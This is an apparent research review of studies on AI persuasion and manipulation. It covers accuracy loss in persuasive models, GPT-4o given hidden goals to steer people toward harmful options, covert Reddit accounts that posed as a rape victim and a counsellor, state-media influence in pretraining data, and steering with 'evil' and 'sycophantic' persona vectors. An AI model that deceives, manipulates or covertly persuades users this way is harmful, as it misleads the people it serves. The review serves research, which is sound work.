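Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had an AI talk with Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. A version that tailored its arguments to the participants' values weakened that belief about as much as one that tailored the information. Both versions checked the participants' claims against the facts, so the study didn't compare a moral appeal alone with a factual one. It suggests that adding a moral appeal to the facts doesn't make them less persuasive.

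### More claims, less accuracy

A more persuasive model does not necessarily leave people better informed, even if it persuades with facts. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated all 466,769 claims in the study and judged 81% of them more accurate than not, but accuracy fell in most of the conditions in which persuasion rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points. Training them to imitate successful conversations raised it by about 5 points but did not make them more persuasive.

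Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the combination of model, training and prompt. These moved opinions by 15.9 points. They contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in a typical conversation in the study. Multiplying these averages gives roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

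The falsehoods do not seem to explain why the models persuade people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. The small drop makes this a fairly weak test, but the researchers also found no sign across the other conditions that false claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps producing claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. False claims can still persuade people, though. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

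Rational persuasion needs reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. The model offers reasons and evidence, so this looks like rational persuasion, but few people can check twenty claims during a nine-minute chat. A conversation with six false claims could well count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even without an emotional appeal.

### Do psychological tactics add anything?

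In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a list of manipulative tactics makes a model more effective. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

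For some participants, GPT-4o was a neutral adviser. For others, it had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option. It received 100 points if they chose that option, 50 if they chose another harmful one and none if they chose the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of established manipulation strategies from psychology, including guilt trips, charm and urgency.

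| Share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, but the pattern is the same.) The hidden goal made a very large difference, while the list of tactics made no detectable difference. For purchases, the list may have made the model's hidden goal easier to notice. Signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by 28.9% of participants who talked to the version with the list, compared with 13.2% for the version without it.

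These results are not enough to conclude that tactics don't matter. The version without a list also had instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities and then choose a strategy. GPT-4o had presumably already learned about guilt trips and flattery, so the list may have added nothing new. The study was also small, with about 39 people in each group making up to three decisions each, so the difference between the two manipulative versions is uncertain by at least 12 points in either direction. The ratings were also more mixed than the decisions, as the list strengthened the shift towards the hidden goal for purchases but weakened it for emotional problems.

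The result fits the Google DeepMind study, in which extra manipulative cues seldom produced more change. It also shows that a finished assistant, despite its safety training, needed only a goal and some encouragement to lead people into bad choices. This is evidence of capability but little evidence of propensity, since somebody had to supply the goal.

### Getting people to act

Opinions are easier to measure than actions, and the tactics that change opinions may differ from those that change actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The models were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults, and in each, a control group of about a fifth of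 the participants had a neutral conversation. People whom a model tried to persuade were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was again among the best at changing opinions, but it was the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, leading them through a ladder of small commitments gained 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies gained 23.7. Overall, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, but with only eight strategies, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship between the two.

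Some of these methods are familiar from sales, such as the ladder of commitments (the foot-in-the-door technique) and asking people to imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. The claim that facts account for most of the persuasive effect should therefore be limited to opinions. Pressure and planning seem slightly more effective than facts at getting people to act, though plain information still achieved about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect. One reason may be that the models mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it and had little need of further arguments.

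How persuasive a model is also depends on whether people know it is an AI. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model argued with participants about everyday matters, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The model had the same instructions in both cases, so its arguments cannot explain the difference.

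Trust may be especially important for fraud. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, reports on a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the con artist builds a relationship with the victim before asking for anything. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, treats relationship-seeking as a capability separate from persuasion and deception. She describes longer studies in which people sought more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Counting factual claims in a single conversation would not measure this kind of influence.

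### Laypeople, debating champions and professional fundraisers

Earlier comparisons of how well models and people persuade gave mixed results. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference. Newer models do considerably better in live conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and its partners, compared them with increasingly skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information strategy from the earlier study. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person.

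| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After about eight hours with the tool, these debaters made 54% more factual claims, but they were not reliably more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

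The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The limits cut the number of claims in the AI's conversations from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned dropped more than their ratings of how well it understood them.

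Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

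The number of claims each side made fits this explanation less well. The 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies that the coached debaters were making only four or five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and did no better. Either additional claims matter less when they come slowly, or the debaters had some skill that made up for making fewer. The AI's lead clearly comes from the volume of its text, and the claims in that text are the most likely reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because the shorter, slower replies were also less enjoyable.

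The researchers also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised 21 pence more per person and the canvassers raised about 7 pence more. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, but participants also reported stronger emotion, more anticipated regret and more pressure to commit with the AI than with the canvassers. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, and they don't establish whether concrete information alone increased donations.

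### Does any of this happen outside the laboratory?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the experimental results have not carried over to real life. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. The covert influence operations that OpenAI described in its first report on them reached almost nobody. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly notes that researchers pay their participants to listen, while a campaign first has to win people's attention.

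The sceptics are probably right about elections so far, but their evidence is much more about how many people chatbots reach than about how well they persuade them. If all of the 1.7% who replied had moved by ten points, as people do in the experiments, the average shift across all the voters the campaign texted would be 0.17 points, far too small to show up in a poll. So we should expect no visible swing even if the chatbots were as persuasive as the laboratory results suggest. Most AI-generated advertisements, meanwhile, are not conversations.

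The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and neither still had an effect on donations. A lasting shift of 1.9 points is small but still surprising after one short chat, and it weakens the argument that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

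Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory, though researchers obtained it unethically. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. A fine-tuned assistant thus behaved like a con artist in a real setting, apparently with success, but there seems to have been no honest version to compare it with, so it is unclear whether the lies helped. Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and rates current AI as more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional persuader.

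An ordinary assistant has much less trouble getting people's attention than a campaign does. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and they want an answer. But the chatbot's replies usually aren't aimed at moving the user in a particular direction. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) lists cases in which people have used AI for that purpose, including extremist recruitment and false identities for job applications, but notes that such cases don't show how effective the influence was.

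### Losing the con artist's language

If fine-tuning removed every trace of false scarcity, the model could no longer mention remaining places or midnight deadlines in the earlier sales letter for an investing course. It might instead write a calm page with fifteen figures, four of them wrong, about past students' returns, the cost of waiting and the fees of rival courses. The classifier from the Google DeepMind study would probably flag nothing in this letter. But the letter could be more persuasive than the original if readers respond to it as participants responded to political arguments.

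A model could therefore lose all its con-artist language and remain highly persuasive. Developers have good reason to keep the most effective method for changing opinions, since a model that can explain a subject in detail can also argue one side of it in detail. They could reduce the harm by making the model's claims more accurate, but the model would keep most of its persuasive power, because accurate claims seem to persuade about as well as false ones.

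None of these experiments included a model that had only been pretrained, so we partly have to infer where the ability comes from. The facts must come largely from pretraining. The habit of setting them out at length, in response to the person asking, probably comes in large part from post-training, as the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests. To find out, researchers would have to count claims, check their accuracy and measure changes of opinion at each stage of training, in addition to the usual count of manipulative cues.

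## How much manipulative rhetoric is in pretraining data, and does it shape the finished model?

Pretraining data contain a lot of persuasive text, but the available counts group it by publisher or genre, not by tactic. State media account for 17.8% of web pages in Uyghur and well under 1% in English. Advertisements and commercial sites supply hundreds of billions of English tokens. Adding state media to a model's training can change the opinions it gives after fine-tuning. It is much less clear whether such text also changes how often a model uses manipulative tactics, such as inventing a deadline or exploiting a fear.

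### State media in 114 languages

The largest count comes from Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They found the web addresses of the news outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They then extracted every page with a matching address from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text for pretraining. This produced 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing copies repeated across web crawls.

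| Language | State media, % of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets, % | Controlled outlets, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The highest shares are mostly in languages with little other text online. The share is 1.0% in Russian, 0.2% in Chinese, and between 0.2% and 0.6% in English, depending on the crawl.

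A count of state media pages doesn't measure how much propaganda the data contains. The database includes any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so it covers the BBC as well as Russia's RT. All the Māori and Nynorsk pages come from editorially independent broadcasters. Controlled outlets also publish football results and weather forecasts, and the count excludes propaganda from private companies and anonymous accounts. About a tenth of the Uyghur pages come from outlets under government editorial control, but the figures don't show how many of those pages are meant to persuade.

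Li and colleagues also found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last part of the rise happened mainly because independent outlets began to block web crawlers. The figures also depend on the 2025 ratings, which the researchers applied to every year and which had just moved the US agency behind Voice of America into the controlled group. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

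### Official wording on other websites

A search by web address misses text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for the wording instead. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripted articles to print. The team collected 530,694 of these and another 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared five-word sequences in the articles with those in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training dataset. They counted two documents as a match if the overlap was large enough that human readers generally suspected copying.

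About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, matched the state articles. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The same method matched 12 times as many documents to the state articles as to a similarly sized set of Chinese Wikipedia pages.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Li and colleagues' 0.2% figure for Chinese therefore probably understates how much official wording reaches a training set, although the two teams searched different collections. A match can also be a page that quotes an official article to criticise it.

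### Sales copy, spam and scams

The nearest thing to a count of advertising comes from *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to sort a large English collection of web pages by register, or kind of text. The register for advertisements and commercial sites held about 421 billion tokens, roughly 15% of the total for the nine main registers. The register for wikis and other information sites held 695 billion. The 15% is only a rough guide to this register's share of the whole collection, because a page can belong to several registers or to none.

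Much of this text must be ordinary product description. A page that accurately lists a kettle's price and features is meant to sell the kettle, but it doesn't manipulate anyone. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses finer categories, with one format for product pages and another for spam, short advertisements, keyword stuffing and pages with no apparent purpose. Neither study separates scams from other selling, and I found no count of scam text elsewhere.

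Developers remove some sales copy for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Myntti and colleagues trained a small model on each register, and the one trained only on commercial text was among the three worst on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu quality filter, which selects educational pages, cuts finance and business (a topic that includes marketing) from 7.5% of the text to 3.7%. A current model's training data may therefore contain much less sales talk than the raw web.

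The web also contains warnings about all these tactics. A consumer agency's page about phishing may reproduce a fraudulent email in full, and a history of wartime propaganda may quote its slogans. Nobody seems to have counted this material either, and it complicates every other count because a classifier might label the phishing page as a scam, public information or both. A model trained on such a page gets an example of the tactic along with an explanation of how it works.

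### From training text to opinions

An early experiment suggests that pretraining alone may be enough to produce effective propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3 write propaganda articles for American readers. Of those readers, 43.5% agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 24.4% of a control group. The model was apparently "davinci", the original GPT-3, which had no post-training, but this is uncertain because OpenAI later gave similar names to fine-tuned versions. If so, this is a rare measurement of how persuasive a base model can be, and the effect is large. The experiment doesn't show which training text the ability came from, or what post-training would have done to it.

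Waight and colleagues tested the influence of particular text by adding it to the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training data had included very little Chinese. They continued pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents, using scripted news for one version, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and from the same years for a second, and ordinary web pages for a third. They then gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning on English instructions and asked each one about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a model that had the same fine-tuning but no extra text.

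After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer to a question in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the comparison model's almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if training had no effect. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also pushed answers in the government's favour, but less strongly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described a democracy. Answers to questions in English also shifted, but less than answers to questions in Chinese.

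The effect of the added text clearly survived a round of fine-tuning, but this was an easy test. The model learned the state articles last before fine-tuning, with almost no other Chinese text to dilute their effect. The fine-tuning was in English, did not concern Chinese politics and included no preference training. The team also replicated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and tried fine-tuning on Chinese translations of the instructions. The experiment measured the model's stance rather than its technique, and a model can describe a government more warmly without using fear, false urgency or any other tactic on the user.

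Commercial assistants have had far more post-training, but they can still reproduce some official Chinese wording. Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. When a model judged the answers, the effect was larger for Claude Opus (88.2%) than for the smaller Claude Sonnet (68.8%). These are old models, but the team replicated the comparison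 on the newest ones available when the article appeared in May 2026.

State media are a plausible cause of the gap between languages, but there are others. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China on average, even when they aren't repeating state media. Post-training may also have changed the English answers more than the Chinese ones, if most of its examples were in English. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. For countries with less press freedom, assistants tended to answer more favourably about the government in the national language than in English. They showed no such tendency for countries with the freest press. This fits the state media explanation, but countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways that could also affect what people write online.

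### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If pretraining leaves lasting tendencies, two different base models should remain different after identical fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage to allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%.

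Each fine-tuned model then had 32 scores, and the researchers measured how far apart the models were on them. Models with the same pretraining were 1.18 units apart on average, and those with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. For fine-tuning data, the corresponding distances were 1.24 and 1.28. Sharing pretraining therefore brought models only about 11% closer together, compared with about 3% for sharing fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, separate groups and 0 for no separation, was 0.104 for pretraining and 0.028 for fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. That seems right as a comparison between the two, but both groupings leave most of the variation between models unexplained.

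In the scores before any swapping, positive values mean the bias that people typically show, and negative values mean the opposite. The certainty effect is people's tendency to give too much weight to sure outcomes. Belief bias is judging an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is, and the researchers scored it separately for valid and invalid arguments.

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained only | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained only | T5, fine-tuned |
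|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The pretrained models show almost none of these biases, while the fine-tuned ones show them clearly. But when the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models kept their negative scores on the first two biases and most T5 models kept their positive ones. Pretraining apparently left a disposition that became visible only after fine-tuning. If persuasion tactics work the same way, the fact that a base model rarely uses a tactic would be poor evidence that pretraining didn't influence the assistant.

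These biases are weak evidence about persuasion, because a model that is swayed by an anchor isn't necessarily more likely to use one on a customer. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and data, so "pretraining" here means everything about the base model. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. These results don't show what preference training would do.

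### Comments in the margins of the pretraining data

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training picks the assistant from characters the base model already knows. If so, the right character should be available from the beginning. Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of values and rules, and had another model use it to write short first-person comments on pretraining documents. For example, partway through a sales page that falsely claims a product is running out, the model might comment that the seller is misleading the reader.

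The researchers added comments to about 10% of the documents. By token count, a safety classifier had marked half of this material as harmful, and the rest was harmless. The harmful documents made up 5.5% of all tokens, which is another indirect measure of bad text, though the classifier detected harm in general, not manipulation specifically. The researchers trained several 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One was trained with comments throughout pretraining, another with comments only near the end, and a third with comments in both periods. One comparison model was trained on ordinary data, and another learned nothing from the harmful documents. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on assistant replies that expressed the same values as the comments.

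The models that saw comments from the start followed the constitution best. They also made better choices in kinds of moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, picking the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Comments near the end of pretraining made no such difference to the dilemmas, but did make the models harder to trick into harmful answers. The advantage of early over late comments grew with scale, from about 4 points in a smaller model with a fifth of the training data to 19 in the larger one.

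Whether the effect lasts depends on the kind of post-training. Raising the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 60% hardly changed the advantage on values. But when the fine-tuning used ordinary assistant replies instead of replies written in the character's voice, most of the benefit on the dilemmas did not appear. Minder and colleagues say fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining, which they call "persona binding".

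They also removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, repeating this for five articles. The model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. This is direct evidence that content found only in pretraining data can show up in the finished assistant's replies. I see no obvious reason for this to be limited to good behaviour, so a con artist's habits might also carry over if fine-tuning happened to connect the assistant to that kind of character.

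The researchers used only supervised post-training, so nobody knows whether the link would survive reinforcement learning. They measured the models' values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, because models this small often hedge when they answer freely. Some of the dilemmas involve deception, but the experiment did not test how the models would try to persuade a person.

### What filtering can achieve

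Some developers already filter propaganda from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. Tilde blocked websites on official blacklists, such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator, to keep out Russian state propaganda. It still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining text, so it sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters of related words and removed the clusters about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of Russian documents.

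The second step filters by topic rather than technique, so it presumably removed independent Russian journalism about the war and histories of how Soviet propaganda worked, along with the propaganda itself. It would also leave in a scare story about vaccines or the economy. If Russian propaganda spreads the way official Chinese text does, the blacklist would miss most copies, because they would be on unlisted sites. The five benchmarks for the base model cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam-style knowledge, so they can't show whether the filter changed the views the model expresses.

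The formula for preference training in the first section suggests that filtering helps most when later training is gentle, and that it protects only weakly against raters who strongly reward a tactic. In the example there, with β at 0.25, raters' liking for false scarcity raised it from 2% of replies to 53%. If filtering had cut the starting rate to 0.2%, and supervised fine-tuning had not raised it again, the same training would have brought the tactic to only about 10% of replies. If raters disliked the tactic, it would appear in about one reply in 27,000 instead of one in 2,700. But with β at 0.1, a tactic that raters like would reach 97.8% of replies after filtering and 99.8% without it.

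The usual objection to filtering manipulative text out of pretraining data is that an assistant has to know a trick to warn people about it. Without that knowledge, it may also repeat propaganda it finds elsewhere. Filtering also doesn't cover the documents that many assistants find by searching the web after training. Li and colleagues had four models answer questions about disputed territories using documents from state media. Compared with using no documents, this lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2.

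Minder and colleagues' results support keeping harmful documents and adding comments to them. The model that learned nothing from harmful documents did worse at following the constitution and on the dilemmas than the models with early comments, and was easier to trick than any model with comments. In a smaller test, the researchers kept the comments but stopped the model from learning the harmful documents. Most of the improvement in following the constitution disappeared, so the comments seem to work best when the model also learns the text they are about.

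On the same constitution test, third-person comments did little better than no comments. Most warnings about scams and propaganda already on the web are in the third person, so they may teach a model to describe a trick without making the assistant less inclined to use it. For scam pages and propaganda, adding first-person objections therefore seems better than deleting the text, but the evidence comes from small models and general measures of values. Deleting spam still makes sense because a model can learn little from it.

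## Do internal representations formed in pretraining persist after post-training?

Representations of at least some broad traits persist after post-training. Directions for "evil" and "sycophantic" behaviour form very early in the pretraining of Olmo 3, and adding those early directions to the released assistant still makes it more malicious or more fawning. This shows that the assistant can express these traits, but not how often it does so without the added directions. Both traits are also much broader than a single tactic such as false scarcity, and no study has followed the representation of one tactic from base model to assistant.

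### How to make a persona vector

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. We can picture this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and persona vectors are directions in that space. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method for finding them. They used assistants, which can play an evil character if a system prompt tells them to.

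Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them stories to continue. One story described a man named Alex who wants to cause harm, and the other described him as having strong moral principles. Each story then put Alex in a situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and the model wrote what happened next. The researchers used 20 situations and five versions of each description, which gave 100 continuations per character. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it expressed the intended character, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both.

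For each version of Alex, they then averaged the model's activations at one layer over the words it had written. They subtracted one average from the other to get the persona vector. Whatever the two sets of stories share, such as wallets, grammar and the name Alex, should roughly cancel out.

To test the vector, the researchers added it back while the model was writing:

steered activation = activation + c × typical length × v ÷ length of v.

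Here v is the persona vector, and the typical length is the average length of the activations at that layer. For "evil" in the base versions of Olmo 3, c was 0.5. If an activation has a typical length of 100 and is at right angles to v, steering adds 50 in the direction of v, which increases the activation's length to √(100² + 50²) ≈ 112 and turns it by about 27 degrees. Steering makes this fairly large change at every token of the model's reply.

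The researchers measured the effect as the rise in the trait score on 20 neutral situations that they had not used to build the vector. As controls, they tried random vectors of the same length, and vectors built from the same stories with the "evil" and "good" labels shuffled. The controls had almost no effect on the trait scores, while the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger. The rise was therefore not just a result of disturbing the model.

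### Early vectors in a finished assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for the traits "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous" at 17 points in the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have formed even earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent stories. Humour developed much more slowly and was still hard to bring out at the end of pretraining.

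After the model had been trained on 21 billion tokens, the researchers prompted it to continue a story in which Alex finds a security flaw in a major system. Without steering, the model generated advice telling readers to protect themselves. When steered with the "evil" vector, it generated a continuation in which Alex could raise an army and take control of the world's economy. The instruction data that the Olmo team added in midtraining can't explain this result, since the model had not yet been trained on it.

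Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the released assistant, though those from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. The researchers also applied the base model's vectors to Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened only the effect of the "impolite" vector, which makes sense because the example replies are polite. DPO then weakened the effects of "evil" and "sycophantic", and the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced them only slightly more.

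The effect of the "evil" vector seemed to rise after SFT. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions, but that can't explain this rise, because the vectors in this comparison came from the base model. A change of format may explain it, since the base model continued plain text while the assistants replied in their usual chat format. The drop at DPO is more convincing because the models before and after it used the same format.

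The team repeated the experiment on Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model. Usable vectors already existed at its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The assistant version was generally easier to steer than Olmo's, but "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it. This may be partly because the researchers steered this assistant less strongly for "evil" (c = 0.3) than for the other traits, though later "evil" vectors worked better in it. The persistence of early "evil" vectors through post-training is the result that matters most for manipulation, and it holds clearly in only one of the two models.

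Moskvoretskii and colleagues slightly overstate their result in Olmo when they describe it as the same direction persisting through training. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Random directions in a space this large would have a similarity very close to 0, so the early and late vectors are certainly related. But when the researchers extracted "evil" from dialogues or short narratives instead of character descriptions, the resulting vectors had similarities below 0.5 to one another, and all of them steered the model towards evil. Many directions seem to produce something a judge would call evil, and post-training left the model responsive to several of them.

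### What a successful push leaves open

Steering tests whether an assistant can express a trait. Because the researcher adds the trait, an assistant that never showed any malice on its own could still give the same result. The drop at DPO shows only that the same steering produced less evil or sycophantic text than before. The assistant could easily also do these things less often without steering, but that needs a separate measurement.

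A second problem is that the push may take a feature far beyond its usual range. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a well-known feature in Gemma 2, a small Google model, that is active when a question mentions a film, player, city or song the model doesn't know. Earlier researchers had made the model decline to answer by pushing this feature up by about twice the typical length of the activations. Che and Li instead took the feature's value for, say, an unknown film and copied it into a matched question about a known one. The model still answered almost as often as before. The feature could make the model decline when pushed far beyond its usual range, but its usual values explained little of the model's behaviour.

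They also tested directions computed, like persona vectors, by subtracting one average activation from another. In Llama 3.1, copying in a naturally occurring value reproduced much of the behaviour, but removing it did little, so the model evidently had other ways to produce it. In Gemma the pattern was roughly the reverse. A direction for refusing requests did have clear effects at natural values, which shows that the method can detect such effects.

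Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered only a quarter as strongly, relative to the activations, as the original Gemma experiments did. They chose this strength to keep the text coherent, but coherent text can still come from activations that no ordinary prompt would produce. Effects also vary a lot from reply to reply. In the final base model, the "evil" vector raised the score by 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27, which suggests that a minority of replies became very malicious while many barely changed. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs failed or had the opposite effect on others.

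Researchers could adapt Che and Li's test to persuasion tactics by having a model write two sales letters for the same course, one with an invented deadline and one without. They would measure the model's activations along a candidate direction as it wrote each letter, then swap the values. If the swap added a false deadline to the honest letter and removed the one in the dishonest letter, the model would very probably be using that direction to produce the tactic. Running the test on both a base model and the assistant trained from it would show whether post-training had changed how the model uses the direction.

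### How much of "evil" is manipulation?

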